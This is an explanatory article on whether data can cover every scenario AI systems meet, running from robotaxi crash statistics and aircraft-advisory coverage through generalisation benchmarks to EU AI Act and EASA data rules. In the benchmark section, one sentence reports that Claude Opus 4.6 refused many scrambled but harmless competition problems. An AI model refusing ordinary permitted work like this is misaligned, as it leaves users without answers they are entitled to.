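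This is the most favourable case, because it assumes no deaths. If one person died, the company would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim. To estimate a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20%, it would need to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles. Lower death rates also take more miles to demonstrate. Showing that cars have a tenth of the human death rate would take 2.75 billion miles without a death.

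Robotaxis have now driven about that first distance. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas up to June 2026. Alphabet's chief executive said in October that the total had passed 300 million, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026).

Kalra and Paddock's threshold requires miles without a death, and Waymo's published figures don't establish that its miles were free of deaths, because the company counts deaths together with serious injuries. It estimates that human drivers would have had about 58 crashes involving death or serious injury over the same distance, and the reported reduction implies that Waymo's cars had three. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* reports that the company doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse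 fatal crashes separately. In addition, the 1.09 figure covers all American roads, whereas Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways.

Waymo's cars have driven far enough to compare their rates of less severe crashes with those of human drivers. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, analysed 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers. It also found 68% fewer crashes of all kinds, although the rate in Austin was 4% higher than for human drivers. These results are good evidence that the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the streets where the cars operate.

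Representative data are much weaker evidence about rare scenarios. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, so they cover Waymo's 300 million miles in less than an hour. If a situation arises once a day somewhere on American roads, and is equally likely on every mile, there is only a 3.6% chance that Waymo's cars have ever met it. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites the safety engineer Phil Koopman, who objects that overall safety figures can make such edge cases seem less important. Waymo's cars could cause far fewer injuries than people do and still fail in a situation that most drivers would handle.

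The rule of three also applies only if the system and its surroundings stay the same. If a company updates its software after 200 million miles, it can count those miles towards the new version only if it assumes the update didn't make the cars more dangerous.

### Counting combinations for an aircraft

A developer can measure coverage directly if a few numbers describe every situation. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) did this in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* for VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They described each encounter with five variables and divided each variable into ranges, or bins.

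| Variable | Bins |
|---|---|
| Height of the other aircraft relative to one's own | 100 |
| Own rate of climb or descent | 32 |
| The other aircraft's rate of climb or descent | 32 |
| Seconds until the aircraft are closest | 60 |
| The system's previous advice | 9 |

Multiplying the numbers of bins gives 55,296,000 combinations. The researchers then ignored the previous advice and considered only encounters in which the other aircraft's vertical rate stays fixed. This left 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 combinations.

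The data came from earlier simulations and had 1.97 million rows, about ten for every combination. They covered only 6,455 combinations, or 3.36%, because the rows were concentrated in a small part of the space. If each row had been an independent draw with every combination equally likely, fewer than ten combinations would probably have been missing. Coverage of all 55 million combinations was at most about 0.1%.

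The researchers next removed combinations that could not physically lead to a near collision, which means coming within 100 feet. With ten seconds left and a maximum climb rate of 3,200 feet per minute, an aircraft can climb 533 feet, so the system can disregard an aircraft that is level and more than 633 feet above. The researchers also removed encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart. The data covered 2,001 of the remaining 76,416 combinations, or 2.62%. More than two thirds of the combinations in the data had therefore been harmless.

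These percentages don't show that VerticalCAS is unsafe or that the earlier researchers did poor work. Nobody had designed the simulations for coverage. Stefani and colleagues used them mainly to demonstrate a method that lists every missing combination, so engineers can simulate those next.

Full coverage wouldn't show that the system works, either. One row is enough to cover a combination, even if the system gave the wrong advice in it. Each height bin also spans 30 feet, so the system may behave well at one point in a bin and badly at another. Halving the width of the bins for height, climb rate and time would raise the number of combinations from 192,000 to 1,536,000, and then adding a variable with ten categories, such as weather, would raise it to over 15 million. VerticalCAS is an easy case, because engineers know which variables matter and how aircraft move. No comparable list of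 variables exists for everything that could happen on a city street.

### Scenarios that nobody can list

The horse in the tunnel is rare but easy to imagine, while other scenarios don't occur to anybody until they happen. In 2015 a company could have carefully listed what its cars might meet in an American city and still left out shared electric scooters, which appeared in large numbers only from 2017.

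Even when we can't list the scenarios missing from a data set, we can estimate how common they are. The Good–Turing estimate gives the combined frequency of all the missing kinds, including those nobody has thought of, as long as the distribution stays the same. It would not have accounted for the scooters, because their arrival changed the distribution. They were absent from the traffic of 2015, rather than a rare part of it that the company happened to miss.

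The economist Frank Knight drew a related distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used *risk* for cases where a probability can be calculated or estimated from past records. An insurer can't predict whether a particular house will burn down, but can estimate the probability by counting fires among thousands of similar houses. Knight used *uncertainty* for situations too unusual to belong to any such group, including many business decisions.

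In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), John Kay and Mervyn King argue that people often don't know enough about what might happen to attach useful probabilities to it. They wrote that we should expect an epidemic from a virus that did not yet exist, and the book came out as COVID-19 was spreading. They could foresee this kind of event, but nobody could have supplied a hospital with X-rays of the disease beforehand.

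The statistician Leonard Savage and his followers hold that a person can always attach a probability to an event, because the probability only has to express how strongly she expects it. The forecasting contests partly support this view, since people and AI systems gave useful probabilities for one-off political and economic events that Knight might have called uncertain. But somebody had already written each question, so the forecasters didn't have to think of the event themselves.

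A forecaster can also give a 2% chance to "something that isn't on my list". That estimate may be a good reason to drive more slowly or keep money in reserve, but it doesn't help a developer collect training data, because she can't write an example of something she hasn't thought of. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard likewise conclude that it is "practically impossible" to account for every change that may happen after a system goes into use.

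### Assumptions in place of cases

A system with the right assumptions can work in scenarios that its data don't contain. A child who has learned to add can add two numbers that nobody has added before. In the first example, gradient descent found w = 2 from two data points, and the model y = 2x then gives the right answer for x = 1,000.

The data alone can't show which assumptions are right, however. The formula

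y = 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)

also passes through both points, because the added part is zero when x is 1 or 2. At x = 3, this formula gives 8 instead of 6, and at x = 10 it gives 92 instead of 20. Gradient descent chose doubling only because the engineer had already limited it to models of the form y = wx.

David Wolpert proved a general version of this point in 1996, known as the *no-free-lunch theorem*. For yes-or-no answers, it implies that all learners have the same average error on unseen inputs if every possible way of assigning answers to those inputs counts equally.

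Suppose a doctor describes patients by ten yes-or-no symptoms, which allows 1,024 combinations, and each combination determines whether a patient has a certain disease. Her records contain 1,000 of the combinations. There are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sets of answers for the other 24. Whatever a learner predicts for them, exactly one set makes all its predictions right and exactly one makes them all wrong. Averaged over all the sets, it gets 12 right, whether it is a large neural network, a coin toss or a program that predicts the opposite of the network.

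Counting all 16.8 million sets equally would be absurd as a description of the world, because most of them have no pattern that connects them with the first 1,000 answers, whereas real diseases usually do follow patterns. The theorem shows that a learner can do better than chance on unseen inputs, but only if its assumptions suit the world, and that the same assumptions would make it do worse than chance in some other possible world. Someone who says that a learner needs only the right assumptions therefore has to explain how she knows they are right.

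Engineers can sometimes exclude scenarios without collecting data on them. Stefani and colleagues removed 115,584 combinations this way, because the laws of motion and the aircraft's maximum climb rate rule out a collision in them. Engineers have tested those laws far beyond this one data set. Assuming that an aircraft approaching from above is a mirror image of one approaching from below would halve the number of combinations to check, but this assumption is more doubtful because many aircraft can descend faster than they can climb. A system built on it might tell a pilot to climb faster than her aircraft can, and simulations based on the same assumption would not reveal the mistake.

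The theorem also matters less when unseen inputs are rare. If the doctor's 24 missing combinations make up 0.1% of later patients, even the worst possible guesses add only 0.1 percentage points to her error rate. For good average accuracy, she needs to assume that the distribution of patients stays the same, but nothing about the missing combinations.

With photographs, though, almost every input is new, and a model has to treat new images like old ones that resemble them in some respect. If it has learned to recognise cows by the background, thousands of photographs of cows on grass won't prepare it for a cow on sand. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their method, since two encounters with similar values for its five variables may be far apart in the network's internal representation. A developer can therefore cover every scenario on her list and still leave gaps, unless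 the model has learned to group cases the way she does.

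## Do more data and newer training methods close the gap?

A developer whose model recognises cows by the grass around them can add photographs of cows on sand, on snow and in car parks. With enough of these, the background no longer predicts the animal, and few customers will send a photograph unlike any in the training data. Researchers disagree about how much of the problem this solves.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, attribute the reliability of newer image models to the breadth of their training data. On this view, broad data includes examples similar to most new cases. Webb, Holyoak and Lu tested GPT-3 on letter puzzles and think large models also acquire general abilities that extend beyond their training data. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, argue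 that neither more data nor larger models will prevent failure on truly new cases, because a network fitted to data only approximates the rule that produced the data.

A correct answer to a question that seems new doesn't prove that a model can handle cases outside its training data, because the data may have included something similar. The companies that build the leading models rarely publish their data, so much of the evidence comes from researchers who removed material from a training set or trained small models on data they made themselves.

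### Why "interpolation" is a poor description

People often say that neural networks interpolate between their training examples and fail when they have to extrapolate. The difference is clear with one variable. If the data cover temperatures from 10 to 30 °C, predicting for 20 °C is interpolation and predicting for 40 °C is extrapolation.

When data have many variables, researchers need a definition of interpolation. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses the usual one, which counts a new case as interpolation if it lies in the *convex hull* of the training data, meaning that some weighted average of the training cases reproduces it exactly. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside an elastic band stretched around them.

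Suppose a data set has 1,000 cases, each described by many independent measurements. The chance that any one measurement of a new case falls between the lowest and highest values in the data is 999/1,001, or 99.8%. If each case has 1,000 measurements, the chance that all of them fall in range is 13.5%. For 3,072 measurements, the number in a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, it is 0.2%. A new case is even less likely to lie in the convex hull of the data, because it can have every measurement in range and still be an unusual combination.

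Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. A new point is likely to fall inside the convex hull of the data only if the data contain more than about 2^(d/2)/d points, which is roughly 11 trillion for 100 dimensions.

Pixels in real photographs aren't independent, but the researchers found the same pattern there. They also looked at the 512 numbers that a trained network computes to summarise each image in ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs. When they compared ten of these numbers, 90% of the test images lay in the hull of the training images, but with 30 numbers only 1% did. Networks classify such images well, so their success can't depend on new images falling inside the hull.

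This doesn't show that networks can handle new kinds of cases. New photographs of a cow on grass and a cow on sand will both be outside the hull, so a developer can't use a definition based on the hull to predict which one her model will get wrong. Balestriero and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and call for better definitions.

*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) replies that images have many pixels but often vary in far fewer ways. If we mark some points on a circle and join them into a polygon, which is their hull, any new point on the circle lies outside the polygon but between two of the marked points along the circle. A model that has learned the curve can handle the new point. Balestriero and colleagues had shown that data on a single curve can fall outside the hull, but that seems a better argument against using the hull to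 define interpolation than against the everyday idea of interpolation. The weather researchers' distinction between storms new to one place and storms new to the whole data set is more useful than the hull because it concerns what the model could have learned.

### Straight lines beyond the data

Rocha and colleagues explain one way a network can be accurate within the range of its training data and wrong outside it. Many networks consist of units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network can only produce straight pieces joined at bends. It can approximate a curve closely with many short pieces, but it continues in a straight line after the last bend.

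They trained networks with twelve such units to reproduce y = x². As they increased the data from 5 points to 150, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, although the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data mostly improved where the network placed its bends. Doubling the number of straight pieces can cut the smallest possible error to a quarter, but only within the range of the data. If the data stop at x = 3, where the curve has a slope of 6, a straight continuation predicts 51 at x = 10 instead of the correct value, 100.

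Rocha and colleagues conclude from such cases that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if what it computes has the same structure as the process behind the data. But a model can be useful without meeting that condition. Astronomers used Newton's law of gravity to find Neptune, even though the law isn't exactly right. The limit on straight pieces also doesn't apply to everything a network can do. A language model that writes "x * x" in a program and runs it will get the right answer at x = 10. GPT-4 similarly did better on shuffled alphabets when it could run code.

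### Image models and broader data

Models trained on ImageNet typically lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a second set of photographs collected by much the same procedure. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, lost only about 6 points. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images from the web with their accompanying text.

Fang and colleagues wanted to know why. They measured *effective robustness*, which is

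accuracy after the shift − the accuracy after the shift that is usual for ImageNet models with the same ordinary score.

If ImageNet models that score 75% on ordinary photographs usually score 63% after the shift, a new model that scores 75% and then 69% has an effective robustness of 6 percentage points. The measure subtracts the usual score because models that score higher on ordinary photographs also tend to score higher after a shift.

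CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, so Fang and colleagues changed one at a time. To test whether learning from text helped, they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. Models trained on this text were no more robust than models trained on ordinary labels for the same photographs. On a broader collection of images, a method that made very little use of language came close to CLIP's performance. Earlier research had ruled out the size of the training set, because randomly discarding part of it lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness about the same. Fang and colleagues concluded that the main cause of CLIP's robustness was its more diverse training images.

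Diverse data could help by teaching a model what a dog looks like in general, or simply by including drawings of dogs. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) favours the first explanation. When the researchers removed the training images most similar to the test images, the model remained far more robust than models trained on ImageNet.

A year later, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that at least 11 million drawings, paintings and other renditions remained after that removal. They trained a classifier to separate renditions from photographs and used it to build cleaner training sets. The table gives accuracy on test sets they cleaned in the same way.

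| 57 million training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing 13 million training photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and hardly changed accuracy on photographs. Adding more photographs didn't remove the disadvantage of training only on photographs. With training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, a model trained only on photographs was consistently about 40% as accurate on most renditions as a model trained on mixed images.

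So most of CLIP's accuracy on drawings came from having drawings in its training data. But 17.8% is far better than guessing, which would score below 1% with hundreds of categories, so training on photographs did help. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. The results support the argument for breadth and a weaker version of the claim that models learn things that apply beyond their data.

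### School mathematics with new numbers

Language models raise the same question, and school mathematics became the best-known test of it. GSM8K is a public set of more than 8,000 word problems that need only basic arithmetic. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of them into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. It also included harder versions with extra clauses, and others with an irrelevant remark. In one of the latter, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

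| Correct answers | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95% | 91.7% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models could not reason logically and instead tried to copy solution steps from their training data. Even in 2024, the results for new names and numbers supported this only weakly, since GPT-4o's accuracy barely fell. The extra clauses also made the problems harder, and a child would probably make more mistakes on them too, though the researchers didn't test any children. The irrelevant remarks were better evidence, because they left the arithmetic unchanged. The full table of results seems to contain copying errors, since the basic and instruction-trained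 versions of several models have identical scores and standard deviations.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the comparison of original and altered problems on 20 of the open models. They used a statistical method that accounts for the dependence between the 50 versions of each problem, and found a significant change in performance for only 8 of the 20 models. The altered problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after adjusting for this, the change was no longer significant in half of the remaining cases. Five of the eight no longer showed a significant change under any of four other prompt formats.

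A drop that isn't significant may still be real, because a test with 100 original problems can easily miss a small drop. Most of the models in the 2024 study did better on the originals, but this isn't strong evidence that they had memorised answers. All the models were tested on the same 100 originals, so if these happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, nearly every model would have shown a drop. Długosz and colleagues didn't repeat the tests with irrelevant remarks.

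Newer models have mostly overcome that problem. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies seven kinds of change to the same 100 problems, each at increasing strength. Only GPT-4o-mini, one of the 2024 models, collapsed when researchers added distracting material. Earlier, *MathRobust-LV* (2025) had still found some loss of accuracy on GSM-Symbolic in every model it tested.

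*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) scrambled the text of competition problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the words or mixing in a second problem. Each prompt explained how to undo the scrambling. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro handled the scrambled prompts well, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused to answer many of them. Open models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average.

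Other changes to the input still lower some leading models' scores. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), models predicted the output of short computer programs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both got 99.1% right on the standard inputs. On altered inputs, GPT-5.2 lost 19.5 percentage points and Gemini 3 Pro lost nothing, so a customer couldn't have used the standard test to choose between them. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that simulated typing errors lowered GPT-5.4's score by an average of 14.7 points when it used extended reasoning, with the largest drop on GSM8K. The paper tested only 100 questions per task, too few to support its broader claim that reasoning makes models more fragile.

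The claim that language models only copy familiar solutions therefore now looks wrong, at least for the leading ones. It is still hard to predict which harmless changes to a problem will cause errors in which models.

### Small models with known training data

Researchers who train a model from scratch know exactly what its training data contains. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) describes small language models that learned to transform strings of letters, such as by moving every letter 13 places through the alphabet, and to write out the intermediate steps. The researchers then changed the combination of transformations, the length of the text or the format of the prompt. The models nearly always gave exactly the right answer on familiar combinations but almost never on new ones, though they could still write fluent steps that looked like reasoning. The paper concludes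 that chain-of-thought reasoning reproduces patterns from the training data and breaks down outside them.

*Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models on repeating patterns. A model has to add two sequences of digits position by position, keeping only the last digit of each sum. If 1, 2, 3 repeats in one sequence and 1, 2 repeats in the other, the answer starts 2, 4, 4, 3, 3, 5. The length of the repeating part is the *period*, so the periods here are 3 and 2.

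The researchers trained models on 50,000 examples with periods from 4 to 14, but left out every pair in which both periods were between 8 and 11. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, got 94.7% of the digits right on familiar pairs, 29.8% on the missing pairs and 22.6% on pairs with a period outside the training range. Guessing would score about 10%. The training data included periods of 8 and 9 many times, but never together, so the test of missing pairs looks like interpolation in the everyday sense.

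Increasing the network from three layers to seven raised the score on missing pairs to 57.2% and the score outside the range to 32.7%. Leaving a smaller gap in the training data raised the score on missing pairs to 56.5%, with almost no effect outside the range, but the researchers also used shorter periods, so the effect of the smaller gap can't be isolated. RWKV, a different network design, learned the task less well, but what it learned carried over almost completely, with scores of 64.4%, 62.6% and 60.4% on the three tests.

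Liu and colleagues conclude that denser data and larger models don't make a transformer learn the rule. Their experiments do show that a transformer can score 95% on familiar cases without learning a rule that a person could state in one sentence. But scores were still rising at seven layers, so the experiments can't show where they would level off.

Much of this may not apply to frontier systems. Their training data include millions of examples each of people explaining a procedure, correcting a mistake and applying an old method to a new problem, while the data for a model trained only on a few letter transformations include none. If broad training data is what makes models generalise, small models trained on narrow data won't show the effect. Liu and colleagues also didn't let their models write out intermediate steps. A current language model could solve their task by writing a one-line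 program, and GPT-6 Astra's results on FrontierMath are hard to explain if its chains of thought work only on close copies of old problems.

Small models are still useful for showing that something can go wrong. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) used one to show that reinforcement learning can fail to generalise. They first trained the model to answer as either "Alice", who helps only with questions labelled A, or "Bob", who helps only with questions labelled B. The questions under the two labels were identical. Reinforcement learning on label A then raised accuracy on that label from 40% to 63% but cut it on label B from 40% to zero, because the model had learned to answer as Alice nearly every time.

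The researchers built the model to fail like this, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has the same result. But it does show that better performance on the training tasks doesn't always carry over to other tasks, even when the model has the knowledge to do both.

### ARC-AGI and unfamiliar tasks

Testing frontier models requires tasks that are new even to a system that has read most of the web. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed ARC-AGI for this purpose in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by filling enclosed shapes with yellow. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to another grid, getting every cell right. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, scores systems on tasks it hasn't published.

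Version 2, from March 2025, has the same format but harder rules. Version 3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small interactive games with no instructions. A player has to experiment to learn what each action does and how to win. The score also depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people, so a system that eventually wins by trying everything scores poorly.

| Version | People | AI systems |
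|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Average of about 64% on a public set of tasks | 75.7% for a preview of o3 in December 2024; 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in early 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Average of 60%; at least two people solved every task | A few per cent at release; 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | People can solve every game | 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 at release; 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026; 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 |

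ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also reports a score of 99.9% for Astra on the same day, from a different *harness*. A harness is the software that passes observations to a model, carries out its chosen actions and controls how much of the earlier game the model can still see. The 62.7% score comes from the standard harness, which doesn't depend on the company behind the model, while the 99.9% score comes from one that uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game.

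The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing Astra with other companies' models, but 99.9% is more relevant to someone judging what Astra can do with good software around it. The 37-point difference also shows that the model could work out far more of the games than its standard score suggests, but failed to retain what it had learned when it used the standard harness.

The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months could mean that models have become better at handling novelty, or that companies trained them on similar games. Keeping the test games unpublished prevents a model from memorising the answers, but not from practising on similar games. Once the format is public, a company can generate thousands of small games that come without instructions and train a model on them with reinforcement learning. OpenAI did something similar with version 1. It told ARC Prize that it had trained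 the o3 preview on 75% of the public training tasks, which the rules allowed because those tasks exist for training.

In early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the puzzles in version 1 and 77.1% on those in version 2, but only 0.37% on the games in version 3. If its high puzzle scores had reflected a general ability to work out unfamiliar rules, it should have done better on the games. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the games also require a long memory and the scoring penalises wasted actions. Even so, the first scores on a new format are better evidence of how models handle novelty than scores six months later, and those first scores have been low for versions 2 and 3.

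The later scores are still informative despite the practice. People who play the games have usually played other video games, and each hidden game still has rules that the player must discover. Astra's result is good evidence that a system can learn unfamiliar games of a familiar type. Its performance on an unfamiliar type of test is still unknown, and the best evidence would be its score on the next format before any company has had time to practise.

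Rocha and colleagues note that on ARC-AGI, systems that write an explicit program for each puzzle do best when the rule combines several precise steps, while networks that produce the answer directly do best when the puzzle depends on visual similarity. A system that can do both, and check its program against the example pairs, can find exact rules that its own network doesn't contain.

### What an agent must know to survive every shift

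In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved that an agent that makes nearly the best decisions across a wide enough set of shifts in its environment must have learned an approximate *causal model* of that environment. A causal model describes which variables influence which others, and how strongly.

The proof works by recovering the causal model from the agent's decisions. Suppose an agent bets each morning on whether a lawn is wet, and wins if it is right. It should bet on "wet" when the probability is above one half. If someone soaks the lawn with a hose with probability q, and p is the usual probability of a wet lawn, the new probability is q + (1 − q)p. An observer who gradually raises q and sees the agent switch its bet at q = 0.2 can solve 0.2 + 0.8p = 0.5 to find that p is 37.5%.

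The observer can repeat this on days when she has made it rain and days when she has prevented it. If p differs, rain affects the lawn. She can then let the agent bet on rain instead, and see whether soaking the lawn changes that bet. It shouldn't, because wet grass doesn't cause rain. An agent that bets correctly in all these situations must have information about the direction of cause and effect, which correlations alone may not provide.

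The theorem holds under these conditions:

- The shifts include interventions on every variable that affects the outcome, and random mixtures of those interventions.
- The agent knows which shift has happened and can adjust its decisions.
- The agent's decisions earn it close to the best possible result under every one of the shifts. The closer it comes, the more accurate the recovered causal model is.
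- The decision affects the agent's reward but not the other variables that determine the reward. In the example, betting doesn't make the lawn wet.
- No single decision is best in every situation.

It also excludes a few special environments in which separate effects happen to cancel out exactly.

The theorem shows that an agent without a causal model will do badly under at least one of the shifts, though perhaps not one that ever happens. It doesn't show that training on broad data produces such a model, or that any existing system meets these demanding conditions. "Learned" here means only that the causal information can be recovered from the agent's decisions, and the network need not contain a causal diagram.

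The theorem gives developers reason to doubt that correlations from a fixed record will be enough, however many cases the record contains. Even a complete causal model might not be enough, because the theorem considers only changes to variables already in the environment. Shared electric scooters, for example, added something to city streets that no earlier causal model of traffic had included.

### Simulated and self-generated data

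If the data lack a scenario, a developer can sometimes create examples of it. A self-driving car company can simulate a horse in a tunnel a thousand times, with different lighting and speeds, without endangering anyone. It also knows the right answer in each case, because it created the scene.

OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) is a well-known example of this working. The researchers trained the controller entirely in simulation and kept varying properties such as friction and cube size. The simulation didn't need to match reality exactly, as long as a controller that coped with all the variations could also cope with the real hand. The hand solved the cube in 60% of attempts when the cube needed 15 turns, but in only 20% when it needed 26.

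Variation helps only with the properties that somebody decides to vary. Suppose a company simulates emergency stops from 20 metres per second, about 45 miles per hour. The stopping distance is

speed² ÷ (2 × friction × 9.8).

On a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, the car needs 29 metres to stop. The company also simulates wet roads with coefficients as low as 0.3, where the car needs 68 metres. On ice, with a coefficient of 0.1, it would need 204 metres. A million more simulated stops in that range wouldn't reveal the problem, nor would a held-out test from the same simulator.

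A generated data set can also teach a narrower skill than its author intended. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 generated problems with one extra clause. The model got slightly better at problems of that kind and worse at problems with two extra clauses.

Models can generate training data themselves, but without an outside check this can lose information. Suppose the driving company's million cases, which already lack about 3,680 of the 10,000 rare scenarios, train a model that reproduces their frequencies perfectly. If the model generates a million new cases to train a successor, about 5,300 of the scenarios will be missing from them. By the tenth data set, about 8,400 will be missing. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) reports this loss of rare cases in real models. Keeping the original data in every training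 set prevents further loss, but it doesn't restore the scenarios that data lacked.

The results are much better when something reliable checks the generated data, as the rules of Go did for AlphaGo Zero and a proof checker can do for mathematics. A model trained on the answers that pass can learn things no person wrote down, but only as far as the checker is right. Medicine and driving have no such checker, so a company has to compare its simulator with measurements from real hospitals or roads, which it can do only for conditions that somebody has measured.

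## What do engineers and regulators require when data cannot cover everything?

Regulators ask a developer to state what a system is for and where it will work, and to show that the data are good enough for that use. They don't ask for data on every possible scenario, because no developer could supply them. Engineers also have to plan for cases outside the stated use, so they try to build systems that notice an unfamiliar input and respond safely.

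### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose applicants or banks decide on loans. The Act's rule on data, published online by the European Commission as *Article 10*, requires training, validation and test data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible ...".

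The Commission's first draft, from 2021, did not include the words "sufficiently" or "to the best extent possible". Read literally, it required complete data without errors, which nobody has. Under the final wording, a hospital that wants an X-ray model only for adults can have complete data without any X-rays of children. If it sells the model to a children's clinic, the purpose changes and the same data are no longer complete. The data must also reflect the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires.

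Developers have to examine their assumptions about what the data measure, find gaps in the data that would put them in breach of the law, and work out how to fill those gaps. They must also look for harmful biases, especially where a system's outputs affect its later inputs, as with the bank whose high interest rates cause the defaults it predicted.

Article 10 sets no number for "sufficiently". Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, but they are late, and legislators gave this as one reason for postponing the rule. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, applies Article 10 from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.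 Most systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their developers significantly change the design, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

### Completeness and representativeness in aviation

Aircraft have their own safety rules, and under the Omnibus, the people who write them must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, had already published guidance in March 2024 on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them.

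EASA wants data sets to be both complete and representative. It calls a data set *complete* if it covers the whole operational design domain (the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work) as thoroughly as the developer's data requirements specify. It calls a data set *representative* if its main characteristics are distributed much as they are among the inputs in actual use.

EASA also expects the test data to cover the whole domain. A random test isn't enough for this. Suppose one landing in a thousand takes place in fog at night. A random test of 10,000 landings will include about ten of these. Even if the system handles all ten, its failure rate in such conditions could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To reduce that figure to 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000 foggy night landings without a failure. The developer could collect those separately and use the random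 test to estimate the average error. Article 10 similarly lets developers meet its quality requirements with a combination of data sets.

Engineers don't yet have a good way to measure the completeness or representativeness of data. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a research report by Airbus Protect, Numalis and the French testing laboratory LNE, reviewed more than 80 sources and used aviation tasks to test the methods that seemed applicable. It identified over fifteen factors that affect the two properties, but no method it tested could isolate even some of them. The methods didn't produce useful results on speech data. They helped experts organise an assessment, but the experts still had to make the judgement.

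The aviation requirements are also not yet final. EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 in response to the AI Act. EASA (2026) released a further draft of its guidance in June, for comment until 12 August. This draft extends to systems that operate with no person present.

### From "all scenarios" to a stated domain

The idea of an *operational design domain* came from the car industry, which uses the term for the conditions in which a whole vehicle should work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that EASA calls those conditions the *operational domain* and uses *operational design domain* only for the machine-learning part. The description of the operational design domain needs more detail. For an aircraft that lands by camera, the operational domain might include airports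 and weather. The operational design domain of the network that reads the images might also include their brightness and sharpness, with the distribution of each.

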